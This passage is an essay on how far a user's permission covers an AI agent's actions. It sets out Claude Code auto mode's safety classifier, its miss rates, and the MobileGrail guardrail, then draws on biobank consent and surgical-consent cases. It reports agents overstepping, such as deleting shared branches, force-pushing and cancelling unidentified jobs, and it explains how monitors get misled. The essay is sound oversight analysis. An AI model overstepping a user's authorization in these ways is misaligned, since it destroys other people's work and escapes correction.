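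### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic applies such a rule in Claude Code's auto mode, where the automatic reviewer is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action it receives. Anthropic built it partly because users were accepting 93% of permission requests anyway.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can freely read and search files and plan its work, since none of this changes anything. It can also do whatever the user has allowed through a narrow rule, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code. It can write and edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits through version control, the system that stores earlier versions of a project. Everything else goes to the classifier, including running system commands, making web requests, using outside services, starting helper agents and changing files elsewhere on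 the machine.

The exemption for project files assumes that version control can undo an agent's edits, but it can only restore what it has stored. Developers often keep files with passwords or local settings out of version control, so an agent that overwrites one of those may destroy the only copy. Anthropic also tells the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, but this rule has no effect on edits that bypass the classifier. When Lim and Neo's simulated users only asked questions and agents changed the code anyway, the changes were the kind of project edits that would normally be exempt.

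When auto mode starts, it also suspends some permissions the user has given, namely rules known to let the agent run any code, such as unrestricted access to the command line. Many users create these rules for convenience while approving actions by hand. If the rules stayed in force, the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier. Anthropic is in effect declining to honor a blanket authorization, on the assumption that the user wanted fewer interruptions and wasn't thinking about what the rule allowed.

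For each action it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's own messages, because the agent could lead it to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a file or web page might contain text written to manipulate the classifier.

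When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier can often recognize a dangerous action from the command alone, but it needs the user's messages to determine whether the user asked for it.

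The classifier follows a fixed order. It first checks the action against more than twenty default block rules, which cover irreversible destruction, sending data to outsiders, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, and bypassing review or affecting shared systems. It then considers a short list of exceptions, and finally whether the user authorized the action, treating anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. The order of the steps suggests that this last principle matters mainly for actions that already match a block rule. If it applied to every action, it would forbid almost everything an agent does, because users rarely dictate individual commands.

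The default exceptions fit this reading. They let the agent install a software package named in the project's own list and upload its work to the branch it is using for the session. Someone has already specified the exact package in writing, although not in the current conversation.

### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

Both of these requests come from Anthropic's incident log. In the first, the agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select the ones it considered old, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's reasons for blocking this, besides the doubt about which copies the user meant, are that the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible.

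The agent had made three choices for the user. It decided that "clean up" meant delete, that "branches" included those on the server, and that its pattern matched what the user meant by "old". Each choice was plausible, and a colleague who knew the project might have made the same ones. But if any of the three was wrong, other people could lose work.

A clearer instruction would be "delete the branches on the server that nobody has changed since January". It specifies the operation, the location and a rule for selecting the branches. Anthropic doesn't say whether that would be enough or the user would have to name every branch. However, in its examples, Anthropic faults agents for choosing an operation or a target themselves, but never for applying a rule the user had stated. A broad authorization can therefore probably satisfy the classifier if the user's words determine the operation and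 its targets.

"Cancel my job" is more exact. The user has named the operation, indicated whose job it is and implied that there is only one, but hasn't given the job's identifier. The agent relied on a similar name, which is poor evidence of ownership. A more careful agent would have looked for jobs started from the user's account. If it found exactly one, "my job" would have identified it as precisely as a job number.

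The classifier can't distinguish an agent that found a job's identifier from one that made it up. Both would issue a command to cancel a job whose identifier the user never mentioned, and the classifier doesn't receive the search results. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it in exchange for protection against planted instructions. The user may therefore have to answer a question that the agent had already answered correctly.

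The wording of the user's reply probably matters too. If the user replies "cancel job 4417", the classifier can check that number against the command. A bare "yes" should help less, because the classifier doesn't receive the agent's messages and so may not have enough information to determine what the user agreed to. This is a practical reason, apart from any principle about consent, to have the user identify the item in the reply.

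### Permission passed through other agents

Authorization gets harder to trace when an agent delegates part of a task. Suppose the user asks for a review of old branches, and the main agent tells a helper agent to delete twelve of them. In the helper's session, the main agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so the deletion looks fully authorized.

Anthropic runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task to a helper, because it can still compare the assignment with what the user wrote and block the assignment. The classifier runs again when the helper finishes, because a web page or file may have misled the helper along the way. If it finds a problem then, it adds a warning to the results but does not discard them. This warning comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, so prevention depends on the check at delegation and the review of each action the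 helper takes.

OpenAI's 2025 rules required every helper agent, including any helpers it used in turn, to work within the original scope and respect later changes to it, including an order to stop. Both Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent a permission from expanding as it passes from one agent to another. Anthropic checks each handover, while OpenAI required the assistant to pass the limits along.

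### How often the classifier is wrong

Auto mode's classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no filter, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors after each step on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | Size | Error | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
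| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 by releasing actions that the quick filter had flagged, some of which are dangerous. The share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, so the quick filter would have stopped about three-fifths of those that got through both steps. Anthropic chose this balance deliberately, because an agent that is wrongly blocked every dozen actions would be tiresome to use.

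The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, a sample small enough to be compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Oversteps that nobody noticed are missing, and they may be harder or easier for the classifier to catch. Both rates describe a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model could do better or worse.

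In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, which was that the action would delete something or change shared infrastructure. But it wrongly treated a real sign of consent in the conversation as covering that action.

In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes submitted for review). The agent force-pushed, which overwrites the version on the server and can erase other people's work. Anthropic's classifier treated the request as approval, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once, and the classifier treated that as permission to do it again. Anthropic says the classifier found "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the user had consented to the action's full effects. The company tried rewording the classifier's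 instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

The classifier had already identified the actions as dangerous, but it failed to compare the user's words with the specific action about to be taken. Better detection of dangerous actions therefore won't remove most of these errors. Requiring the user to name the operation and the target before an irreversible action would make this mistake less likely, because "clean up the PR" would clearly not meet that requirement. People make the same mistake with each other's consent, which is part of why medicine and law have so many rules about it.

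Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number." It regards auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but the classifier as arguably a step backward for those who carefully approve every action by hand. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Missing details and new operations

*MobileGrail* distinguishes between filling in a detail and adding an operation, which could make it easier to compare a user's words with an agent's actions. If the user only tells the agent to do what Ella says, and she writes "send me 200 euros", Ella is the one who decides to make a transfer. If the user had said "pay Ella up to 300 euros for the tickets", the user would have chosen the operation, the recipient and the limit, and Ella's message would only supply the amount.

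The MobileGrail guardrail, a small model that runs on the phone and checks each action before the agent takes it, applies this distinction by keeping a running record in two parts. One part lists what the user has authorized, including details the agent has looked up to complete the request. The other lists instructions that only appeared on the screen and actions that conflict with what the user authorized. In one example, the agent has to transfer money to someone. At the second step, it finds that person's number in a WhatsApp chat, and the guardrail adds the number to the authorized part. At the sixth step, the agent selects a different recipient. The guardrail may block the agent from then on, and must do so by the ninth step, when pressing "Confirm" would send the money.

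The researchers compared 35 pairs of cases to test whether the guardrail was judging authorization and not just how an action looked. Each pair contained the same action, once with the user's authorization and once without. A version of the guardrail with the full record judged both cases correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 when the part of the record about authorization was removed. The record helped, but the guardrail still misjudged at least one case in the other 13 pairs. The unauthorized cases also came from staged attacks, so the results are weaker evidence about overeager agents.

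MobileGrail and auto mode treat looked-up details differently. Once the MobileGrail agent has found the right number, that number becomes part of the authorization. In auto mode, a job identifier the agent found remains the agent's own choice. Much of this difference arises because MobileGrail's guardrail can check the screen to see where the number came from, while auto mode's classifier would have to rely on the agent's account. Auto mode's strict rule is therefore partly a response to missing information, and it doesn't prove that a looked-up detail can never count as authorized.

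The distinction works best when the user's verb is precise. "Pay", "cancel" and "delete" each name one operation, but "clean up", "fix" and "sort out" can cover many. Deletion could count as a new operation or as a way of cleaning up, depending on how one reads the verb. Steps that a task requires but the user didn't mention are also hard to classify. For example, tidying the history of a pull request that is already on the server usually involves a force-push, so an experienced developer might think the request obviously permits one. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, the force-push could count as "logically dictated" by the request, although the assistant would still have had to limit irreversible side effects. Anthropic counts the same step as a miss because the user never named it.

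Anthropic's answer seems better for irreversible actions. Users can permit a force-push in a few words if they know the cleanup involves one. Those who don't know can't have meant to permit it, and they are the most likely to be surprised by the result.

### Does strict reading make agents useless?

People delegate a task because they don't want to specify it fully. If an agent treats every unmentioned step as forbidden, the user has to work out the steps in advance or answer questions throughout, and may find it quicker to do the task themselves. Askell and Carlsmith, both at Anthropic, lend this objection some support by warning about excessive caution.

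In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told the assistant to ask its questions at the start, so that the agreed scope settles the most important uncertainties and prevents unnecessary interruptions later. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, since this could teach people to confirm everything automatically. Asking early works when the assistant can foresee what it will need to know, as when booking flights and a hotel, but it works less well for cleaning up a folder, because nobody knows what is in the folder until the assistant has looked.

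Anthropic replies that the strict rule applies to few actions and that a mistaken block causes little disruption. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and it usually finds one. Auto mode prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a rate of 0.4%, a mistaken block would occur about once every 250 actions. Users can also add trusted services and their own exceptions, which reduces blocks in familiar work.

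However, the 0.4% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because most ordinary actions are harmless and nobody expected the classifier to block them. The objection concerns irreversible actions that the user wanted. If only 100 of the 10,000 actions were of that kind, and all 40 or so mistaken blocks fell on them, the classifier would have blocked about 40% of them while its overall rate remained 0.4%. Anthropic doesn't report the rate for that group, so its figure shows that the strict rule is tolerable across a whole session, but not how often it blocks a deletion the user asked for.

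*MobileGrail* provides some evidence that blocking can help an agent finish its work. In a test with 110 phone tasks, many of them containing attacks, adding the guardrail raised completed tasks from 48 to 58, because the agent received an explanation after each block and returned to the user's request. Part of that gain must come from keeping the agent away from the attacks, which an ordinary task wouldn't contain. The guardrail also blocked at least one step in 15.7% of a separate set of 210 harmless tasks, which would be a considerable nuisance in daily use.

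How much the objection matters also depends on whether the agent has a reversible alternative. An agent that isn't allowed to delete emails can archive them, and one that isn't allowed to send a message can leave a draft, so the strict rule delays only the last step. Buying a nonrefundable ticket has no such substitute. The agent can compare flights and fill in the form, but under the strict rule the user loses the ticket if the fare expires while the agent waits for an answer.

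## What did biobanks learn from specific, broad and blanket consent?

Medical researchers needed permission for actions they couldn't foresee long before AI agents existed. A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data for research. Donors usually give a sample once, and researchers may use it for decades, often in studies nobody had thought of when the donor signed the consent form.

Before biobanks became common, researchers normally asked each participant for consent just before a study began, and that consent covered only that study. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) points out that biobank samples may go into dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. UK Biobank set out to recruit 500,000 people. If it started 100 projects a year and asked every donor about each one, it would send 50 million requests a year, or about two a week to each donor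 for life.

### What the donor decides

Ethicists have proposed several ways to ask less often, or to make asking easier.

| Model | What the donor decides | What happens when researchers propose a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Study-specific consent | Whether to take part in one described study | The biobank asks again |
| Tiered consent | Which categories of research may use the sample, such as cancer research | Staff decide whether the study fits a permitted category |
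| Broad consent | Whether to accept the biobank's stated aims, limits and system of review | A committee checks the study against those terms |
| Blanket consent | Whether to donate at all | The study can go ahead without a check against the donor's wishes |
| Dynamic consent | Preferences that the donor can change online at any time | The biobank follows the current preferences, which may require it to ask |

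Another model, meta-consent, lets donors choose how the biobank asks for their consent. A donor could give broad consent to public health research but require the biobank to ask separately about any study with military uses.

People use the terms "broad consent" and "blanket consent" loosely. *'It is an entrustment'* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2017) defines broad consent as covering future research of any kind under appropriate governance, so only the governance separates it from blanket consent. In *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, a study of Malaysian biobanks, everyone interviewed said the biobanks used broad consent, but what they described was closer to blanket consent. A broad authorization for an agent can become a blanket one in the same way. A user who lets an agent delete "old files" has set a limit, but the limit has no effect unless the agent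 or the harness checks each file against it.

### Can people consent to research nobody has planned?

Critics of broad consent say that nobody can make an informed decision about unknown research. Hofmann (2024) argues in *From consent to authorization* that consent requires understanding, competence and voluntariness, and that donors lack understanding if nobody can describe the future studies to them. He concludes that broad consent isn't really consent. Some patient representatives have similar doubts. One interviewee in *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* said, "I don't know enough about what's happening".

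Defenders of broad consent reply that donors are agreeing to a framework, which they can understand when they sign. In an example from the Ethics Blog (2013), the biobank stores the sample for certain kinds of research, an ethics committee reviews the research, and a code hides the donor's identity. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) judged broad consent a good ethical solution for long-running biobank research. *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples* (Grady, Eckstein and colleagues, 2015) reports that a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health also favored it, provided that someone oversees the later research and donors keep receiving information where feasible.

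Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, compare broad consent to asking a friend to order for you at a restaurant. You don't need to know every dish on the menu, but you do need to know how your friend will choose. The comparison is a good objection to the claim that people can never validly agree to something unknown, since they do so all the time. It is a poor guide to how much they should delegate, because a friend knows your tastes and a bad choice spoils only one meal. An AI agent told to delete "whatever I won't need" may know very little about the user's needs, and its mistakes may be permanent.

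Hofmann's alternative is also closer to broad consent than his criticism suggests. Under what he calls conditioned authorization, the parties agree on the status of the material, the risks and benefits, links to other data, the conditions for starting new research, and what happens if someone breaks the terms. The donor still permits studies that nobody can name yet. *Broadening consent*, which calls the usual arguments for broad consent flawed, also accepts that people can authorize future research on donated material. So the dispute is partly about whether the word "consent" fits. Hofmann's most useful addition, which a setting such as "Always allow" lacks, is a plan for breaches that covers who is responsible and how they will compensate the donor.

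### Does the risk depend on the study?

Mikkelsen and colleagues make what seems a better argument for broad consent. In a drug trial, the main danger comes from the drug, so participants need to hear about that particular trial. Once a biobank has a sample, further research on it carries almost no physical risk. The main danger is that personal data will leak, which depends much more on how the biobank stores and shares data than on any one study's topic. Asking donors about each study would therefore distract them from the main risk. A single, longer conversation at the start can cover the biobank's security and policies.

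This argument supports broad authorization for only some of an agent's actions. The risk that an agent will leak a password depends largely on its safeguards, so the user can sensibly decide once whether to trust it with an account. But the risk in deleting a file depends on the file, and general information about the agent won't reveal that there is a tax document among the old downloads.

Donors' values raise a similar problem. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a woman who agrees to cancer research, assuming it won't involve cloning human tissue. Cloning later becomes an important technique, and the biobank uses her sample because nobody recorded her assumption. They use the example to argue against tiered consent, whose categories record what a donor permits but not why, though they concede that broad consent also gives only shallow protection here. The Downloads instruction also leaves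 out the user's reason, which is probably to clear out things they no longer need. An agent that knew this reason would have grounds to stop at the tax document.

### Who checks each new use?

Under broad consent, donors don't decide on each study, so someone else has to. Mikkelsen and colleagues want biobank administrators or an ethics board to check, as a separate step, whether a proposed study falls within what the donors agreed to. A separate check makes sense because a safe and valuable study can still fall outside that agreement.

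*Lessons from HeLa Cells*, a review of the ethics of human tissue research, notes that ethicists commonly see broad consent as "consent to governance". It criticizes a proposed US rule that would have made broad consent standard while removing ethics board review of later uses. Tindana and colleagues, drawing on research in Ghana and Kenya, describe donors as entrusting their samples to an institution. They consider this acceptable only if there are genuine efforts to make the institution trustworthy.

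An agent's closest equivalent to an ethics committee is an automatic reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. But a committee can read a plan for the whole study and question the researchers. The classifier can do neither, and it sometimes treats a vague request as permission.

An organization could have a person check the agent's actions, such as an administrator who approves deletions on a shared drive. Someone using an agent at home usually has no such person, so either the software or the user has to do the checking. If neither does, a broad authorization lacks the safeguard that Grady and colleagues made a condition of broad consent.

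### The Havasupai case

In 1989, members of the Havasupai tribe in the Grand Canyon asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University why diabetes was increasing in their community. He brought in a geneticist. The tribal council approved a study of diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, and researchers collected blood until 1994. Accounts of the number of donors differ, and the highest is about 400. The consent form allowed research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that donors believed the researchers would study only diabetes.

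The researchers didn't find the genetic link they were looking for and abandoned the diabetes study in 1991. They and others then used the blood in studies of schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. The donors didn't know this until 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned at a dissertation presentation what had happened to her sample.

This is a clear case of scope creep, although some of the new uses were further from the original permission than others. The written form arguably covered schizophrenia, which is a behavioral or medical disorder. The university's ethics board had approved research on it, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. But donors said that nobody had made this clear to them, and that they would have refused because of the stigma of mental illness. The migration research went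 beyond both the form and what the donors had understood, because migration isn't a disorder.

The tribe sued in 2004, and much of the litigation concerned procedure. The trial court ruled against the plaintiffs because it found they had not followed Arizona's rules for giving notice of a claim, according to Johnsen's 2008 opinion for the appeal court, *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation*. In April 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. It also agreed to return the blood samples, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. Mello and Wolf (2010) observe in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent for later, unrelated studies.

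The ethics board's approval of the schizophrenia research suggests that checking a use against the written consent isn't enough when participants understood it more narrowly. Anyone reviewing an agent's permission should therefore see the conversation in which the user gave it, as well as the resulting setting. The participants' permission also outlasted its purpose. If a user lets an agent delete files to make room for a software update, the agent should stop once the update is installed, even if the setting still allows deletion.

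### What do donors want?

*Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports a June 2014 survey of a nationally representative US sample. Of the 2,654 people invited, 1,599 completed it. Respondents read about a fictional biobank and five consent policies, then said which policies were unacceptable and which was the worst. The survey's "blanket consent" was less extreme than the name suggests, because a committee would review every project for its benefit to society and its protection of privacy.

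| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| Blanket consent with a warning that some research may raise moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| Blanket consent with information on current projects and a chance to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Blanket consent, except for kinds of research the donor rules out | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Consent for each study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

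About as many people rejected blanket consent as rejected study-by-study consent. Few thought any of the compromises was the worst policy, but more than a quarter found each one unacceptable. The wording may have affected the answers, because most descriptions mentioned a drawback, such as the cost of contacting every donor again.

The survey also asked people whether they would give blanket consent themselves, first in general and then if researchers might use their donation in a particular way. The paper's counts imply that about 68% were willing at first, but only about 50% if the research might include developing safer and more effective abortion methods. The permission was the same in both questions, but a concrete example changed many answers. An agent could likewise show the user some of the files that a rule would delete before asking them to approve the rule.

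What people say they prefer also depends on the alternatives. De Vries and colleagues cite a review of US research which found that slight majorities supported broad consent when it was the only choice offered, but only a minority favored it when there were other options. *Many want consent options in biobanking* describes an earlier US survey in which 48% were willing to give broad consent and 42% wanted the biobank to ask them about each study. *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia* reports that most respondents to a Latvian survey preferred study-specific consent. None of these people had to answer two requests a week, so the surveys can't show whether they would still want to be asked after a year of such requests.

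### Does dynamic consent solve the problem?

Dynamic consent is meant to suit donors with different preferences. Those who want to decide on every study can do so through a website, while others can give one broad permission and hear nothing more. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare et al., 2017) presents it as a potential solution to some of the challenges of modern biomedical research.

The Ethics Blog objects that dynamic consent would make hundreds of thousands of donors into lifelong gatekeepers for research. Mikkelsen and colleagues worry that donors answering consent requests at home may have a relative looking over their shoulder and no professional to notice that they have misunderstood. BMJ's *Medical research with human samples and health data* (2024) questions the assumption that dynamic consent respects people's autonomy better than broad consent does.

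Sheehan and colleagues add that frequent requests could cause consent fatigue, so that donors stop responding or agree without reading. Donors would then be giving something like blanket consent by default. But Sheehan and colleagues also note that a dynamic system can let them turn the questions off, which partly answers this objection.

Much of this debate rests on predictions. Sheehan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may not be a problem in practice, and response rates from working platforms are too scarce to settle the question. Useful data would include how many donors answer each request, how many open the study description first, and whether either figure falls over the years.

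*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that would record every planned and past use of a sample, with a language model to explain the record to any donor who asked. Donors could change or withdraw their consent, but they wouldn't have to keep making choices. One of the paper's listed affiliations is a company, AminoChain. A similar record of an agent's actions would help users notice scope creep, but it would protect a file only if the user saw the planned deletion in time to stop it.

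### Broad consent in US regulations

The Common Rule is a set of US regulations for federally supported research on people. Researchers who wanted to reuse identifiable samples or data used to have to get consent for the specific study or ask an ethics board to waive that requirement. A revision that institutions had to follow from January 2019 added broad consent as a third option.

*Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020) explains that a broad consent form must describe the types of research, the information or samples involved, the kinds of institutions that might use them, and the period of use, which can be indefinite. If donors won't hear about individual studies, the form must tell them so and add that they might have refused some of those studies. Few software permissions include a warning like this. For the Downloads instruction, it would be, "This may delete files you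 would have kept if asked."

If someone declines to give broad consent, the ethics board can't later waive the need for consent. This protects people who say no, but it also gives researchers a reason not to ask, because without a refusal they might still get a waiver. Users who refuse an agent's request need the same protection. If an agent asks to delete a folder and the user says no, it shouldn't treat an earlier general instruction as permission.

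It is unclear how often US researchers use the new option. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* reports that broad consent in general has become more common, but that doesn't show how much of the growth comes from the Common Rule. In *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) explain that researchers may avoid the option because they can use samples and records without notice, consent or outside review once they remove the identifying details. Careful rules about permission may have little effect if avoiding them is easier than following them.

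### Should a permission expire?

Rothstein and colleagues also argue that one-time consent doesn't protect people adequately over the long term. They describe a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank a sample and access to current and future health records. Years later, those records may include mental illness, drug use or domestic violence. The donor could withdraw, but probably doesn't remember giving the permission, so the right to withdraw offers little protection unless someone reminds them of it.

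Rothstein and colleagues propose that US health privacy rules limit access to future identifiable records to a fixed period, such as five years, after which the biobank would have to ask again. The biobank would keep the samples and earlier records of donors it can't find by then. Other donors might refuse, but Rothstein and colleagues argue that inconvenience to researchers doesn't override the right to stop participating. In Europe, new rules limit permits for the research use of electronic health data to 10 years, with a possible extension of another 10. But UK Biobank's consent form allows access to participants' records even after their death.

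A standing permission for an agent has the same problem because it covers things that don't exist yet. A user who lets an agent empty the Downloads folder every month may have only installers there today. Two years later, the folder may contain signed contracts, and nothing will have prompted the user to reconsider.

### How agents differ from biobanks

Donors who withdraw consent can't undo completed studies, but they can usually stop future research on their samples, unless the biobank has removed the details needed to find those samples. A user who withdraws permission after an agent has deleted their only copy of a file can't recover it.

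Asking is also much easier for an agent, which can often reach the user within seconds, while a biobank has to trace thousands of people, some of whom have moved or died. Refusals also do less harm. If many donors refuse, the remaining sample may be biased and the research less useful to everyone, whereas a user who refuses to let an agent delete a file usually loses only a little disk space.

These differences weaken the case for copying broad consent when an agent's action is irreversible. Biobanks moved away from study-specific consent largely because it was impractical and because the main risks did not depend on the particular study. Neither reason applies to a user who is at the keyboard while an agent deletes files. But an agent can ask questions much faster than a biobank can. If it asked separately about each of the 300 old files in Downloads, the user would get about as many requests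 in one afternoon as the imaginary UK Biobank donor would get in three years.

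## When may a surgeon do more than the patient agreed to?

Biobanks moved away from asking donors about each study partly because they had so many donors. A surgeon has only one patient to ask, but that patient is often unconscious when the surgeon finds something unexpected. Surgery can also be irreversible, like deleting the only copy of a file. Courts have ruled for more than a century on how far a surgeon may go beyond the patient's consent, and most of the rulings depend on whether the extra step could have waited.

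### The wrong ear

In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient in St. Paul, Minnesota, agreed to an operation on her right ear, where a specialist had found a polyp and suspected diseased bones. A blockage had kept him from fully examining her left ear. Once she was unconscious, he examined it again, found it in worse condition than the right, and operated on it instead. He did it skillfully, but she said it had greatly impaired her hearing.

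She sued for battery, which means touching someone without permission or a legal excuse. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that a patient's consent authorizes a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". A surgeon can therefore commit battery even when acting competently and in good faith, although a jury should consider good faith and any benefit to the patient when setting damages. The first jury had awarded $14,322.50, but the trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court upheld his order.

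The surgeon argued that the patient's family doctor had been in the room, had confirmed the diagnosis and had not objected. The court replied that she had brought him to calm her nerves, and that there was no evidence that he could consent to a different operation for her. By the same reasoning, an automatic reviewer that lets an agent's command through has not authorized it on the user's behalf.

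The surgeon also argued that the left ear was an emergency. The court accepted that a surgeon may extend an operation to treat an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health if left alone. But he had found the disease in a separate examination, after deciding that the right ear didn't need the planned operation, and the evidence didn't establish that the left ear needed immediate treatment.

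### Necessity and convenience

In the Canadian case *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a badly diseased testicle and removed it. The patient sued, and the court ruled for the surgeon. According to Wheeler's *The ear, the tube, and the testis*, the court found the removal necessary because leaving the apparently malignant testicle in place would have led to serious harm or death.

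In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), an obstetrician performing a caesarean section found fibroids (growths) in the patient's uterus. He thought another pregnancy would be very dangerous, so he tied her fallopian tubes, which sterilized her. This time the court ruled for the patient. It awarded her $3,000, according to Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy*.

Both surgeons were trying to protect their patient's health, and both spared the patient a second operation. The cases differed in how soon the harm would come. The testicle was already diseased, whereas the fibroids would endanger Murray mainly if she became pregnant again, so she had time to decide. Waiting might have meant another operation and another anesthetic, but the court thought she should have the choice. Wheeler, who directs a clinical law department in Britain's National Health Service, concludes that if a problem can safely wait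 for a later operation, the surgeon should leave it until the patient can decide.

Under this test, a surgeon may go beyond the patient's consent only if the extra step is needed to prevent serious harm, delay would be dangerous, and the patient can't answer in time. It isn't enough that the patient will need the treatment eventually, as Mohr probably did for her left ear.

It isn't always clear whether extra surgery is necessary or merely convenient. *English law for the surgeon I* (Jerjes, Mahil and Upile, 2011) discusses a patient who had agreed to the replacement of a leaking breast implant. The surgeon found disease around it and removed breast tissue. The patient received £20,000 because she had not consented to the removal and it was not an emergency. Jerjes and colleagues call the case controversial, since a surgeon who left diseased tissue behind might have breached the duty of care.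 But a surgeon who leaves the tissue in place can still explain the problem once the patient wakes and offer a second operation to treat it.

Jerjes and colleagues also describe the surgeon's reasons in *Marshall* a little differently. In their account, he said he had to remove the testicle for the hernia operation to succeed, as well as to preserve the patient's life. If the success of the original operation were reason enough, an agent could use the same argument to remove almost anything that got in its way. The danger to the patient, which is the reason Wheeler gives, is a much better basis for the decision.

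Lawyers often say that a patient in an emergency has given "implied consent". *Torts -- Doctor's Liability for "Unauthorized Operations"* (Skinner, 1956) calls this term erroneous because the patient hasn't agreed to anything. The law excuses the surgeon for acting as if the patient had. That excuse covers only what the emergency requires, though real consent might have covered more.

The UK's medical regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), applies the same principle in *Decision making and consent* (2020). In an emergency, if a patient can't decide and the doctor can't find out what they want, the doctor may give only treatment that is immediately necessary to save the patient's life or prevent a serious deterioration. If there are several options, the doctor should choose the one that least restricts the patient's rights and future choices.

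The law also considers reversibility in some psychiatric emergencies. Under *Treatment of community patients not recalled to hospital*, a part of the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can't use an irreversible treatment if their justification is the need to prevent a serious deterioration.

### Why one court gave surgeons more freedom

In *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), the Supreme Court of North Carolina took a more permissive view. Phoebe Kennedy had agreed to have her appendix removed. During the operation, her surgeon found enlarged cysts on her ovaries and punctured them. She later argued that she hadn't authorized this, but the court ruled for the surgeon.

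The court starts by describing how surgery worked when judges developed the strict rule about consent. Surgeons operated in the patient's home, and the patient was usually awake, so the surgeon could stop and ask. If the patient passed out, relatives were usually nearby.

Anesthesia and hospitals changed this. An anesthetized patient can't answer, the relatives may be several floors away, and the surgeon often can't finish diagnosing an internal illness until after the incision. Kennedy's surgeon would have had to leave her unconscious while he took off his gown, looked for someone who could consent, and scrubbed again. His alternative was to close the incision and tell her about the cysts later.

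The court also adopted an argument from *Bennan v. Parsonnet*, an earlier New Jersey case. An unconscious patient needs someone to make decisions. If the patient hasn't appointed anyone, the law should give that role to the surgeon, because the patient chose the surgeon, trusts the surgeon's judgment, and would presumably rely on it.

The rule that followed applies only when the patient cannot consent and nobody with authority to consent for them is immediately available. The patient's earlier consent to a major internal operation then counts as general unless there is proof to the contrary. The surgeon may treat any diseased or abnormal condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgment requires it.

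Skinner thought the decision went further than any earlier case. Kennedy's surgeon had testified that she might not have needed an operation on the cysts for two or three months, if ever. Three of the four earlier decisions the court relied on for its rule and reasoning involved an emergency or a danger to life or health. Skinner also pointed out that the new rule let surgeons decide for themselves what an operation should cover, and that the court had not said how far they could go.

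The decision is easier to accept than the rule because the facts favored the surgeon. Five medical experts supported him, and the court noted that Kennedy had offered no real evidence that the puncture injured her. She also kept her ovaries. Even under this rule, Murray's obstetrician would probably have lost, because tying her tubes didn't treat the fibroids. It prevented a future pregnancy, which she might have wanted.

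An agent's closest equivalent to "the area of the original incision" may be the folder it is working in. That is a weak limit, because files in the same folder can be unrelated. Agents also have no body of accepted practice comparable to what the five experts described, so "sound judgment" would mean little more than whatever the agent decided.

### Forms that seem to permit everything

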